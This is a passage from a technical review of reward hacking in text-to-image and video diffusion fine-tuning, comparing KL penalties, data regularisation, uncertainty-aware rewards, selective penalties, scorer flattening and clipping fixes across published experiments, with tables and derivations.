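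The mismatch can also make the penalty too strict. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* uses the term "reference mismatch" for preference data whose features differ from those of the pretrained model's images. If people consistently prefer something that the model rarely generates, a pull towards the prior works against the improvement they want. The penalty is then largest where the scorer has the most data, because it measures distance from the pretrained model's images rather than from the preference data.

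## What have experiments with penalties for leaving the prior shown?

A model trained with a KL penalty usually produces better-looking images than one trained equally long without the penalty, but it usually also has a lower reward. The penalty may only slow the optimisation, in which case stopping the unpenalised run earlier would work just as well. Or it may give better images at the same reward, which stopping earlier could not do. Distinguishing these explanations requires comparing models with matching rewards.

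### Raising the KL weight in PRDP

In 2024, *PRDP* (proximal reward difference prediction) turned reward fine-tuning with a KL penalty into a regression problem. For the best trade-off between reward and the divergence of whole denoising paths, every path $\tau$ satisfies

$$\log\frac{p_\theta(\tau)}{p_{\text{ref}}(\tau)}=\frac{r(x_0)}{\beta}-\log Z .$$

As in Diffusion-DPO, the unknown $Z$ cancels in a comparison of two paths, $a$ and $b$, for the same prompt:

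$$\log\frac{p_\theta(\tau^a)}{p_{\text{ref}}(\tau^a)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(\tau^b)}{p_{\text{ref}}(\tau^b)}=\frac{r(x_0^a)-r(x_0^b)}{\beta}.$$

The model generates pairs of images, and training reduces the squared difference between the two sides. The paper proves that the loss is zero for all pairs only at the optimum. (The model can't change its starting noise, so it can reach zero only if that noise barely affects the reward. This is roughly true of the random 50-step sampler that PRDP uses.)

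The most relevant experiment, in the *PRDP* supplement, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the 45 animal prompts for 250 epochs of 512 images each. It used the aesthetic predictor as the reward and held out HPSv2 and PickScore.

| Model | Aesthetic score (reward) | HPSv2 | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 5.49 | 0.2836 | 0.2155 |
| DDPO, no KL penalty | 9.52 | 0.2629 | 0.1989 |
| PRDP, $\beta=0.1$ | 9.70 | 0.2647 | 0.2038 |
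| PRDP, $\beta=1$ | 8.62 | 0.2794 | 0.2199 |
| PRDP, $\beta=10$ | 7.45 | 0.2841 | 0.2212 |

PRDP with the weakest penalty produced images that did not follow their prompts, as DDPO did. With the strongest penalty, its gain in aesthetic score was 47% of the largest gain, and both held-out scores were slightly higher than the pretrained model's. The held-out scorers take the prompt into account, but they use the same CLIP base as the aesthetic predictor, and no people judged the images.

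The table doesn't show whether the penalty beats early stopping. DDPO must also have scored about 7.45 at some point before reaching 9.52, and its held-out scores at that point may have been just as good. Only the rows for DDPO and PRDP with $\beta=0.1$ have similar rewards. PRDP did slightly better, but its penalty is so weak that the difference could easily come from the training algorithm.

The published code averages the log ratios over the 50 denoising steps instead of adding them up, so $\beta=10$ corresponds to 0.2 in the notation used so far. For training on HPSv2, whose scores vary much less, $\beta$ was $3\times10^{-5}$ or lower. At $3\times10^{-5}$, the training target for two images whose HPSv2 scores differ by 0.01 is a difference of 333 in their average log ratio per step, which is so large that the penalty can hardly have restrained the model. Clipping the updates kept training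 stable, and without it PRDP was unstable even on the 45 prompts. A paper can therefore include a KL term in its objective without testing the penalty's effect.

### Flow-GRPO with and without the penalty

Liu and colleagues compared models with and without a KL penalty at nearly equal reward. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium both ways on each of three rewards, and tuned the penalty's weight so that the divergence stayed small and nearly constant during training. The last five columns are scores on DrawBench, whose prompts cover a wide range of subjects.

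| Training reward | KL weight | Result on the task | Aesthetic | DeQA | ImageReward | PickScore | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained) | – | – | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 | 22.34 | 3.33 |
| GenEval | 0 | 95% | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 | 21.16 | 2.94 |
| GenEval | 0.04 | 95% | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 | 22.37 | 3.51 |
| Text rendering | 0 | 93% | 5.13 | 3.66 | 0.58 | 21.79 | 3.15 |
| Text rendering | 0.04 | 92% | 5.32 | 4.06 | 0.95 | 22.44 | 3.42 |
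| PickScore | 0 | 23.41 | 6.15 | 4.16 | 1.24 | 23.56 | 3.57 |
| PickScore | 0.01 | 23.31 | 5.92 | 4.22 | 1.28 | 23.53 | 3.66 |

On GenEval and text rendering, the unpenalised models lost quality on all five measures. The penalised models did as well, or nearly as well, on the tasks, kept most of their aesthetic and DeQA scores, and improved on the other three measures. Training took longer with the penalty. Liu and colleagues conclude that a KL penalty is not equivalent to early stopping, which differs from what Gao and colleagues found for language models.

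With PickScore as the reward, the penalty barely changed the quality scores. Liu and colleagues suggest that PickScore overlaps with the scorers used for evaluation. Without the penalty, however, the outputs converged on a single style, and different starting noises gave almost the same picture. The penalty reduced the PickScore gain of about 1.7 by 0.10 and prevented this convergence. The evidence for the effect on variety is a set of example images, because the study didn't measure variety and none of the five scorers measures it.

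The fall in DeQA from 4.07 to 2.77 is too large to dismiss, but all these quality scores come from other networks. In Hong and colleagues' test with pairs of images, DeQA detected distorted objects no better than chance, and the aesthetic predictor did worse. The penalised models could therefore have defects that the table doesn't show. Liu and colleagues report occasional hacking on certain prompts even with the penalty.

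It is also unclear how long the unpenalised GenEval model kept training after it first reached about 95%. Once a reward is near its ceiling, further updates can change the images a lot without raising the reward. The strictest test of early stopping would compare the penalised model with the first unpenalised checkpoint to reach the same score.

Still, there is a good reason why a penalty could work well for GenEval. Suppose a fraction $\delta$ of the prior's images pass a check, and the tuned model should raise this to $s$. The nearest distribution to the prior makes passing images more common and changes nothing else about them. Its divergence is

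$$s\log\frac s\delta+(1-s)\log\frac{1-s}{1-\delta}.$$

Raising the GenEval score from 63% to 95% takes 0.29 nats if every prompt starts at the average pass rate, and somewhat more if the rates vary. A model can therefore score almost perfectly on GenEval while staying very close to the prior, but training without a penalty does not favour that solution over more distant ones. PickScore has no comparable ceiling, so each additional gain moves the model further from the prior.

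### The finding that KL only changes the speed

*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, from May 2026, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In its experiments, training on human-preference scorers made the images converge on recurring styles, colours and templates. Rule-based rewards usually did worse damage, such as missing or simplified backgrounds and repetitive structures. A KL penalty slowed the rise in reward, but once the penalised run reached a reward comparable to the unpenalised run's, its images showed similar hacking. The paper concludes that KL mainly changes how quickly the optimisation proceeds.

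This is the right comparison, but the paper reports only how the images looked. It doesn't give the KL weight, the rewards at which the runs were compared, or any held-out scores for them. The evidence is therefore weaker than Liu and colleagues' table, though people looking at images can notice a missing background that a scorer doesn't detect.

The paper mainly contributes a training method with a new kind of critic (the network that predicts the final reward). The critic starts as a copy of the diffusion model, so it already handles noisy inputs, and it works on the compressed latent without decoding it into pixels. The method learned faster than DDPO and GRPO, and it reached 0.976 on GenEval in 300 iterations with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. A more effective optimiser also exposes flaws in the reward sooner.

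The paper's method optimises several rewards together, with a separate critic output for each, instead of relying on a KL penalty. The table shows its results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The second row uses a separately trained model for each column.

| Training | GenEval | HPSv2.1 | CLIP similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained) | 0.201 | 0.175 | 0.228 |
| One reward at a time | 0.976 | 0.364 | 0.303 |
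| All three together | 0.924 | 0.313 | 0.277 |

Joint training kept 93% of the gain on GenEval, 73% on HPSv2.1 and 66% on CLIP similarity. In the example images, a model trained only on GenEval drew the right objects in front of bare backgrounds, and adding a human-preference reward made the scenes richer. The added reward encourages the model to draw a background, which GenEval ignores because it checks only objects. All three scores were training rewards, so they don't show that the images improved in any other way. According to the paper, using multiple rewards delays hacking and makes it milder but doesn't eliminate it, and early stopping remains an important safeguard.

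### Can both findings be right?

Both studies used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, so the choice of model doesn't explain their disagreement. Both also trained on GenEval, text rendering and PickScore, but their setups differ in other ways.

The critic study switched off classifier-free guidance, which lowers the pretrained model's GenEval score to 0.20, compared with 0.63 in Liu and colleagues' study. By the formula above, going from 0.20 to 0.976 requires a KL divergence of at least 1.46 nats, about five times the minimum for Liu and colleagues. Without guidance, a penalty also pulls the model towards a prior that produces worse images. The critic study's GenEval reward was also all or nothing, whereas Liu and colleagues gave partial credit.

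The KL weight could explain much of the rest. A penalised model's average reward can't rise above the level that maximises its penalised objective. If the reward has no ceiling and the penalised run still catches up with a strongly optimised unpenalised run, the weight must have been too small to restrain it much, so comparing the two at equal reward is almost bound to show little difference. This argument doesn't apply to GenEval, where both runs can come close to the maximum score.

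The two studies may also have examined different kinds of damage. Suppose an image has two independent features, $a$ and $b$, and the reward depends only on $a$. Tilting the prior by the reward changes $a$ but not $b$. Unpenalised training does not constrain $b$, so noisy updates can shift it arbitrarily. If people dislike the change in $b$, a KL penalty prevents the damage without lowering the reward. But if a higher $a$ itself makes the image worse, for example because an object detector works best on plain backgrounds, two models with the same average $a$ have the same problem, whether or not they were trained with a penalty.

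This explanation would fit most of the evidence. DeQA measures low-level distortion, which GenEval doesn't reward, and the penalty removed nearly all of that distortion. Bare backgrounds probably make GenEval's objects easier to detect, and the critic study found that they persisted. Liu and colleagues' aesthetic scores also fit, since they fell slightly on both rule-based tasks despite the penalty. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. A direct test would need to vary the KL weight on one model and have people judge backgrounds and distortions separately at several matched reward levels.

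### A penalty on every step, with a weight that doesn't transfer

Even where a penalty helps, its weight may be hard to choose. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the larger Stable Diffusion XL with DRaFT-1, using PickScore or HPSv2 as the reward, and tried eight KL weights between 0.1 and 50. Stable Diffusion XL gave high-quality images at a weight of 10, but Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that weight and did best at 0.1. The two models have similar architectures, so the best weight for one model is a poor guide even for a similar one. Each training run took 32 GPU-hours.

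LoRA scaling, which multiplies the learned change in the weights by a factor $\alpha'$ between 0 and 1 after training, needs no such search. The paper shows that this is also a penalty for leaving the pretrained model, measured in the weights instead of the outputs. Near the tuned weights $\theta^*$, the training loss is approximately quadratic with some curvature matrix $H$. Adding a penalty of strength $\alpha$ for distance from the pretrained weights $\theta_{\text{base}}$, measured with the same $H$, moves the minimum to the point where

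$$H(\theta-\theta^*)+\alpha H(\theta-\theta_{\text{base}})=0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta=\theta_{\text{base}}+\frac{1}{1+\alpha}\,(\theta^*-\theta_{\text{base}}).$$

Halving the LoRA weights therefore corresponds to $\alpha=1$. The approximation is accurate only near $\theta^*$, so it is unreliable for very small values of $\alpha'$.

Both methods restrain the whole denoising process. The paper argues that this is wasteful because early steps determine which of several possible pictures emerges, while late steps add detail. A penalty should be strong early on to preserve variety and weak later so that the model can produce the details people prefer. Flow-GRPO's penalty instead weighs changes most heavily near the end.

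The proposed remedy, annealed importance guidance (AIG), mixes the score functions of the pretrained and tuned models during sampling:

$$\gamma(t)\,s_{\text{ref}}(x_t)+\big(1-\gamma(t)\big)\,s_\theta(x_t).$$

The pretrained model's weight $\gamma(t)$ (not a guidance scale here) falls from 1 in pure noise to 0 in the finished image, so the pretrained model lays out the image and the tuned model finishes it. A user can change the schedule without retraining, but the sampler has to run both networks at every step where both have nonzero weight.

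At a given reward, AIG stayed closer to the pretrained model's variety than KL penalties or LoRA scaling did. One of the measures, a new one called spectral distance, compares how widely two sets of images spread in the feature space of a recognition network. It ignores shifts of the whole set, so a new style doesn't increase the distance as long as the images vary as much as before.

The comparison puts the KL penalty at a disadvantage, because training backpropagated both the penalty and the reward through only the last denoising step. A penalty that also corrected the early steps directly might have preserved more variety. In a study with 36 participants and over 1,500 votes, people judged AIG's images more varied and higher in quality than those from DRaFT without any penalty, but they didn't compare AIG against a KL penalty. AIG leaves the last steps entirely to the tuned model, so it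 offers little protection against fine textures that raise the reward score but don't appeal to people.

### Measuring the penalty on real data

The usual penalty compares the tuned and pretrained networks' predictions on noisy images that the tuned model has produced. In *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2025) consider this the penalty's main defect. As the tuned model drifts, it produces noisy images unlike any in the pretrained network's training data. The pretrained network's predictions on those images are unreliable, so a small difference between the two networks' predictions doesn't mean that either is good.

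The problem appeared in experiments on Cosmos2.5, a family of video models. With Flow-GRPO and a large KL penalty weight of 0.1, the measured KL levelled off halfway through training, yet later checkpoints still produced videos with noisy textures. A stable KL is therefore not enough to prevent reward hacking. This is consistent with the limits on rare exploits from the previous section, which apply only when the divergence is small. A video has so many dimensions that the KL can level off at a value far too high for those limits to rule anything out.

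Their method, data-regularised diffusion reinforcement learning (DDRL), swaps the two distributions in the KL divergence. The forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,p_\theta)$, averages over a fixed dataset instead of the tuned model's output. NVIDIA, where part of the team works, gives as an advantage that this dataset doesn't depend on the regions where hacking may occur. Minimising the forward KL over noised data is the same as minimising the ordinary denoising loss. Each update therefore does two things:

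1. It generates a group of videos or images for a prompt, scores them, and makes the steps that led to above-average results more likely.
2. It adds noise to an example from the dataset and trains the model to remove it, exactly as in pretraining.

The dataset can contain real images or images that the pretrained model generated in advance. The method doesn't need to keep a copy of the pretrained network in memory during training.

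Simply replacing one KL with the other would change the optimum. Ye and colleagues avoid this by also transforming the reward. In the notation used here, with $Z=\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{data}}}[e^{r/\beta}]$, they maximise

$$-Z\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[e^{-r(x)/\beta}\right]-\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,p).$$

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to $p(x)$ is the same for every $x$:

$$-Z\,e^{-r(x)/\beta}+\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p(x)}=\text{const}.$$

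Setting the constant to zero gives $p(x)=p_{\text{data}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}/Z$, which already sums to one and is therefore the solution. This is the usual tilted distribution with the data distribution in place of the prior.

The experiments leave out the transformation and use ordinary normalised rewards, so the theorem doesn't cover the method that was tested. Maximising the plain reward with a forward KL penalty gives

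$$p(x)=\frac{\beta\,p_{\text{data}}(x)}{c-r(x)}$$

for a constant $c$ above the highest reward. In the previous section's example with three kinds of image, this raises the exploit's share to 91% at $\beta=0.25$, compared with 72% for the tilted distribution.

As a distance between distributions, forward KL guards less well against rare exploits than the usual KL does. If an exploit goes from one in a million outputs to 10% of them, the usual KL rises by 1.06 nats, but forward KL rises by only 0.11. Forward KL is better at preserving variety. Reducing a style from 50% of outputs to 1% raises forward KL by 1.61 nats and the usual KL by 0.64.

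DDRL's resistance to artefacts therefore probably has another cause. The network uses the same weights for all denoising, so continued training on clean examples may keep it from learning to produce strange textures anywhere. Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues saw grainy artefacts when they stopped training on real images, which is consistent with this explanation.

### What people preferred

Ye and colleagues' study relied on human votes, unlike the KL comparisons described so far. Fifteen researchers made about 9,600 side-by-side comparisons without knowing which model had produced which result. The study included both Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO, a similar method that has no KL penalty and instead gives all samples in a group the same starting noise.

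After 256 iterations on the smaller Cosmos2.5 model, the voters preferred DDRL's videos in 32% of comparisons with the pretrained model and the pretrained model's in 16%. The rest were ties. DanceGRPO and two versions of Flow-GRPO, with weights of 0.001 and 0.01, won only 4–8% of their comparisons with the pretrained model and lost 32–84%. These methods had reached higher rewards, so this was clearly reward hacking.

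For the main comparison, Ye and colleagues stopped training at 128 iterations for every method to limit the damage. They tested two model sizes and two reward models, on videos generated from text or from an image. DDRL won more votes than it lost in all 24 comparisons with the pretrained model and the two other methods. Some margins were only 3 to 5 points, small enough to be chance in a single comparison, but chance is very unlikely to explain 24 results in the same direction.

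These results don't show that the other methods were always harmful. For text-to-video on the smaller model, with VideoAlign as the reward, DDRL beat the pretrained model by 22.9 points but beat DanceGRPO by only 10.5, so DanceGRPO's videos may well have been better than the pretrained model's at that stage. DanceGRPO also had the highest reward (0.715, against 0.604 for DDRL and 0.408 for the pretrained model). Flow-GRPO's reward was the same as the pretrained model's, so its penalty had prevented any measurable gain.

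The most useful result for judging KL penalties comes from a smaller test on images, in which Ye and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to render text. They used images from the pretrained model as DDRL's dataset. A method's vote margin is the percentage of comparisons it won against DDRL minus the percentage it lost.

| Method | Text accuracy (reward) | Vote margin against DDRL | CLIP similarity | PickScore | ImageReward |
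|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.566 | – | 0.321 | 0.865 | 1.13 |
| DanceGRPO, no KL penalty | 0.846 | −53.0 | 0.309 | 0.837 | 0.80 |
| Flow-GRPO, KL penalty | 0.845 | −22.1 | 0.313 | 0.855 | 1.03 |
| DDRL | 0.823 | 0 | 0.320 | 0.865 | 1.14 |

DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO have practically the same reward, but people rejected DanceGRPO's images far more often. Flow-GRPO also has better held-out scores. This supports Liu and colleagues' claim that a KL penalty can improve images at equal reward. The support is indirect because voters compared each method with DDRL rather than with the other, and the two methods also differ in their starting noise, number of steps and use of guidance.

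The same table also supports the critic study. Flow-GRPO had a KL penalty, but its images still tended towards simple scenes with large, centred captions, and all three held-out scores fell below the pretrained model's. In Liu and colleagues' own text-rendering experiment, though, ImageReward and PickScore rose. The prompts may explain the difference. Liu and colleagues trained on short requests for a sign with given words, while Ye and colleagues' examples include street scenes and landscapes, where a model can sacrifice much more of the picture to the text.

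DDRL's advantage is less certain than its vote margin suggests, because its text accuracy was about two points lower than the other two methods' and it achieved only 92% of Flow-GRPO's gain. If the last few points of accuracy do the most damage, a slightly earlier Flow-GRPO checkpoint might have narrowed that margin.

Human votes are too expensive for routine monitoring, and Ye and colleagues have found no reliable automatic substitute. They suggest warning signs, including a sudden jump in reward and a sharp drop in its spread. They also report that when a model's denoising loss rises by more than 10%, most of its outputs are hacked. DDRL minimises that loss directly, so the loss would be a poor measure for comparing DDRL with other methods.

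### Changing the anchor or the distance

*Centered Reward Distillation* (March 2026) anchors the tuned model to the guided version of the pretrained model. This addresses a mismatch in the critic study, where a penalty would pull the model towards unguided images that few users would want. But guidance itself moves samples away from the prior and reduces their variety, so a model could match this anchor perfectly and still be less varied than the prior.

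The usual penalty depends partly on the intermediate denoising steps a model takes to produce an image, although people see only the final image. Penalising only changes in the final distribution would leave the model free to change those steps. That might preserve more variety at a given reward, but testing this would require comparing the two penalties at matched reward. Such a penalty still couldn't correct for a scorer that overrates images the prior already produces often.

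## How can search be kept where the scorer is reliable?

A KL penalty keeps a model's outputs close to those of the pretrained model, whether or not the scorer rates those outputs correctly. A more direct approach is to estimate which outputs the scorer is likely to misjudge and steer the search away from them. This approach is only as reliable as the estimate, which can miss errors when the scorer is confidently wrong.

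### Lowering the reward where the scorer is uncertain

*Bridging Model-Based Optimization and Generative Modeling via Conservative Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) considers a laboratory that has measured the activity of many DNA sequences and wants better ones, but new measurements are expensive. The laboratory trains a scorer $r$ on the old measurements and fine-tunes a diffusion model against it. The model may then generate sequences that aren't realistic DNA, or realistic sequences of a kind that the scorer has barely seen.

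Their method, BRAID, has a separate term for each problem. With $g(x)\ge0$ as an estimate of the scorer's uncertainty, it maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[r(x)-g(x)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}).$$

The best solution is the tilted distribution with $r-g$ in place of $r$. The KL term keeps the output realistic, but it can't replace $g$, because the prior also generates sequences unlike any the laboratory measured.

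Uehara and colleagues estimate the uncertainty in two ways. The first feeds the scorer's last-layer features into a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its training examples. The second, the bootstrap, trains several scorers on random resamples of the data and uses their lowest output as $r-g$.

In the earlier example with three kinds of image, exploits made up 72% of the output at $\beta=0.25$, and average true quality was −0.48. The scorer overrates the exploit by 4. If $g$ is 4 for the exploit and zero for the other images, exploits almost disappear and average true quality rises to 0.86. Even $g=1$ for the exploit reduces its share to 4.5%, because the tilt is exponential. But if $g$ is zero for the exploit too, the output stays the same.

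### What the guarantee requires

Write $q$ for true quality, and suppose that $|r(x)-q(x)|\le g(x)$ for every image the prior can generate. Let $J(p)$ be average true quality minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, and let $\hat J(p)$ be the same with $r-g$ in place of $q$. BRAID's solution $\hat p$ maximises $\hat J$. For any other distribution $p$,

$$J(\hat p)\;\ge\;\hat J(\hat p)\;\ge\;\hat J(p)\;\ge\;J(p)-2\,\mathbb{E}_p[g].$$

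The first step holds because $r-g$ never exceeds $q$, and the last because $r-g$ is never more than $2g$ below $q$. If $p$ is the prior, fine-tuning can lower average quality by at most twice the scorer's average uncertainty on the prior's images.

Uehara and colleagues then bound $\mathbb{E}_p[g]$ by $\sqrt{C\,\mathbb{E}_D[g^2]}$, where $D$ is the distribution of the scorer's training data and $C$ is the largest value of $p(x)/D(x)$. BRAID therefore does nearly as well as any distribution that the scorer's data cover well. This addresses the mismatch between a new generator and an old scorer, which a KL penalty doesn't measure.

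The assumption about $g$ is hard to satisfy. Suppose a bootstrap has four scorers with independent errors, each equally likely to overrate or underrate a given image. All four overrate it one time in 16, and optimisation pushes samples towards those images. Real bootstrapped scorers also share an architecture and most of their data, so their errors aren't independent.

### Tests on sequences and images

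The sequence experiments used about 700,000 DNA sequences and 300,000 RNA sequences with measured activity. Uehara and colleagues trained one network on part of the data to stand in for the laboratory. They trained the scorer on the rest, after removing the top 5% of DNA sequences and the top 40% of RNA sequences. Both versions of BRAID found sequences with higher activity, as predicted by the stand-in network, than fine-tuning with the same KL weight but no uncertainty term.

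BRAID was also tested on images by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5. The LAION aesthetic predictor stood in for true quality, but an image scored zero if LLaVA didn't detect the requested object in it. The training scorer was a smaller network trained to imitate the predictor on about 255,000 photographs. BRAID again had higher true scores than the baseline.

Both methods could use the stand-in for true quality to choose settings and stopping points, so the baseline also benefited from good early stopping. BRAID's advantage therefore came from a better path through training, not only from stopping at a better time. But the training scorer and the aesthetic predictor both use CLIP features, so the experiment can test for errors caused by a small network and limited data but not for a blind spot in CLIP itself.

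### GARDO penalises only suspicious images

He and colleagues object that an ordinary KL penalty also restrains images whose rewards are correct. GARDO, their method from December 2025, tries to penalise only the suspicious ones. On top of Flow-GRPO, each round works as follows:

1. Generate 24 images for a prompt and compute their rewards and advantages.
2. Rank the images by the training reward and by two auxiliary scorers, the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward. An image's uncertainty is the share of other images it beats on the training reward, minus the average share it beats on the auxiliary scorers.
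3. Apply the KL penalty only to the most uncertain images, initially the top 10%.
4. Multiply each positive advantage by the image's distance from its nearest neighbour in the feature space of DINOv3, a vision network.
5. Replace the reference model with the current model once the KL loss exceeds a threshold, or after 100 updates at the latest.

An image that beats 95% of the others on text rendering, but only 30% on aesthetics and 20% on ImageReward, has an uncertainty of 0.70. Images that rank low on the training reward don't need a penalty, because training already moves the model away from them.

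In the fourth step, the distances are usually well below 1, so the formula as written mostly gives near-duplicates less credit, although He et al. describe the step as amplifying varied images. The formula doesn't change negative advantages, so a broken image can't earn credit by being unusual.

The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium after 600 training steps on text rendering and 2,000 on GenEval. It leaves out the two auxiliary scorers, which influenced training. Variety is the average distance between images for the same prompt.

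| Training | Task reward | PickScore | CLIP similarity | HPSv3 | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained) | – | 22.40 | 28.2 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| Text, no KL penalty | 0.93 | 21.82 | 27.9 | 8.11 | 18.2 |
| Text, KL penalty on all images | 0.86 | 22.45 | 28.6 | 9.89 | 21.3 |
| Text, GARDO | 0.92 | 22.41 | 28.7 | 9.75 | 21.6 |
| GenEval, no KL penalty | 0.95 | 21.92 | 28.4 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
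| GenEval, KL penalty on all images | 0.81 | 22.50 | 28.7 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GenEval, GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 29.4 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

At nearly the same reward, GARDO clearly beats training without a penalty. Its advantage over the ordinary KL penalty is less clear, because the KL-penalty run had better PickScore and HPSv3 results but a lower task reward. On GenEval, GARDO's HPSv3 score also fell below the pretrained model's.

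A test with DiffusionNFT compares models whose rewards are more similar. With an ordinary KL penalty, the model reached 0.90 on GenEval after 1,200 steps, with an HPSv3 score of 10.04. With GARDO, it reached 0.95 after 400 steps, with an HPSv3 score of 12.17. Both models lost at least a third of the pretrained model's variety, so GARDO doesn't reliably preserve variety.

GARDO also learned to do something that the pretrained model almost never does. After training on prompts for one to nine objects, it drew exactly ten objects 38% of the time, compared with 1% for the pretrained model, 9% for a model trained with a strong KL penalty and 28% for one trained without a penalty.

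These experiments test the selective penalty and the moving reference together, so they don't show how much each contributes. Penalising a random 10% of images would be a useful control. Part of the benefit may also come from leaving out the division by the group's standard deviation. He et al. found that this reduced hacking slightly even without a KL penalty, because the division magnifies meaningless differences when rewards are nearly equal.

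### What a moving reference gives up

Suppose training converges fully before each reset and the penalty covers every image. The first round produces $p_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, up to a constant. The second tilts that distribution again, and after $n$ rounds the result is

$$p_n(x)\;\propto\;p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{n\,r(x)/\beta}.$$

Resetting the reference to the current model after each of $n$ rounds gives the same distribution as a fixed reference with $\beta/n$. In the Gaussian example with true quality $x-x^2/4$, each round at $\beta=4$ moves the model only 0.03 nats from its current reference. After 16 rounds, the model is 8 nats from the original prior and the gain in quality has disappeared.

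GARDO replaces its reference model without waiting for convergence, about 20 times or more in a 2,000-step run. The penalty therefore limits how fast the model changes instead of how far it can move from the pretrained model. If a flaw becomes common before a reset, the new reference includes it, and later penalties help preserve it.

### When the auxiliary scorers make the same mistake

Comparing scorers reveals only the errors they don't share. In the earlier model of two scorers with a common error $s$, subtracting one score from the other cancels $s$.

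GARDO's auxiliary scorers are useful in the main experiments because they differ a lot from a text-recognition program or an object detector. The gate may be weaker in another experiment, which trained FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2, because the aesthetic score rose along with HPSv2 in Hong and colleagues' training run.

The rankings also don't reveal a flaw that all images in a batch share. If every image has a bare background, none looks suspicious compared with the others. GARDO adjusts the share of penalised images when the batch's average uncertainty leaves its recent range, but this can't solve the problem. Under the published formula, the average uncertainty is always zero unless some images tie, because without ties an image beats the same share of the others on average, whichever scorer ranks them.

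### Flattening the scorer

*Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (Kim and Sim, 2026) proposes a way to estimate a scorer's unreliability without a second scorer. Kim and Sim compare reward hacking to an adversarial attack, in which a tiny change to an image greatly changes a classifier's output. If a small change to the pixels raises the reward a lot, the gain is probably spurious.

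Their method therefore replaces the reward with the lowest reward among nearby images. With $u=\nabla r/\lVert\nabla r\rVert$ and a small radius $\rho$,

$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho} r(x+\delta)\;\approx\; r(x-\rho u)\;\approx\; r(x)-\rho\,\lVert\nabla r(x)\rVert .$$

This has the same form as BRAID's $r-g$, with the steepness of the scorer as the uncertainty estimate. The method also makes a similar change to the diffusion model's weights. A training step goes as follows:

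1. Generate an image and compute the reward's gradient with respect to the pixels and the weights.
2. Shift the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the reward, and do the same to the image that the shifted model generates.
3. Compute the reward's gradient for this worsened image, and use it to update the original weights.

To first order, the gradient at a shifted image is $\nabla r(x)-\rho Hu$, where $H$ is the matrix of the scorer's second derivatives. This equals the gradient of $r-\rho\lVert\nabla r\rVert$, so the update moves towards images where the reward is high and the scorer is flat.

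Kim and Sim measured sharpness while training Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 with DRaFT. Sharpness correlated at −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward. This is weak evidence that sharpness causes hacking, because sharpness and image damage could both increase with training time.

The training results are more informative. The table shows scores on DrawBench for three gradient-based methods, with and without flattening.

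| Method | HPSv2.1 (reward) | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained) | 24.02 | 21.02 | −0.147 |
| DRaFT-LV | 25.59 | 20.96 | −0.062 |
| DRaFT-LV, flattened | 26.67 | 21.12 | 0.035 |
| AlignProp | 25.12 | 20.98 | −0.033 |
| AlignProp, flattened | 29.59 | 21.51 | 0.268 |
| ReFL | 31.08 | 21.57 | 0.536 |
| ReFL, flattened | 31.67 | 21.70 | 0.671 |

Flattening improved both held-out scores in every case. It also raised the training reward, so it made the optimisation more effective as well as safer. The table doesn't compare models at equal reward, so it can't separate the two effects. On the larger Stable Diffusion 3, two gradient-based methods lowered PickScore slightly below the pretrained model's 22.45, and their flattened versions raised it to 22.51 and 22.61.

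Seventeen people compared images from two larger models with and without flattening. They preferred the flattened versions for appearance in 57–65% of cases and for fit to the prompt in 57–68%. Kim and Sim consider this study too small to be conclusive.

Flattening should work best against the fine noise patterns that gradient-based training can produce. It is less suited to a smooth bias, such as a preference for saturated colours, because the scorer would overrate the neighbouring images too. In its current form, the method also needs a differentiable scorer, which excludes most rule-based rewards.

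### Repairing the clipping in Flow-GRPO

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-Guard*, attribute some hacking to a fault in the optimiser instead of the scorer. Clipping should restrain updates from good and bad images alike. Write $a$ for the distance between the current and previous models' means, divided by the standard deviation of the step's noise. The log of the importance ratio is then

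$$\log\rho_t=-\frac{a^2}{2}-a z,\qquad z\sim N(0,1).$$

Because of the first term, most ratios are below 1 (69% of steps at $a=1$ and 98% at $a=4$). An exact ratio still averages 1 because rare large values balance the rest. Ratios for good images therefore seldom reach the upper limit, while ratios for bad images reach the lower limit more often. In Flow-GRPO's training runs, Wang and colleagues found no clipping at the upper limit at any denoising step.

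GRPO-Guard removes the $-a^2/2$ term and rescales the rest so that the clipping limits apply evenly across denoising steps. It also reweights the updates. In Flow-GRPO, the largest gradients at one noise level were about 20 times those at another, and GRPO-Guard reduced this ratio to about 2.5.

The table compares the two kinds of clipping after equal numbers of training steps, without a KL penalty. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium was trained with Flow-GRPO and FLUX.1-dev with DanceGRPO. Quality is the average of the HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward scores relative to the pretrained model, whose value is 1.

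| Model and training reward | Reward, ordinary | Reward, GRPO-Guard | Quality, ordinary | Quality, GRPO-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
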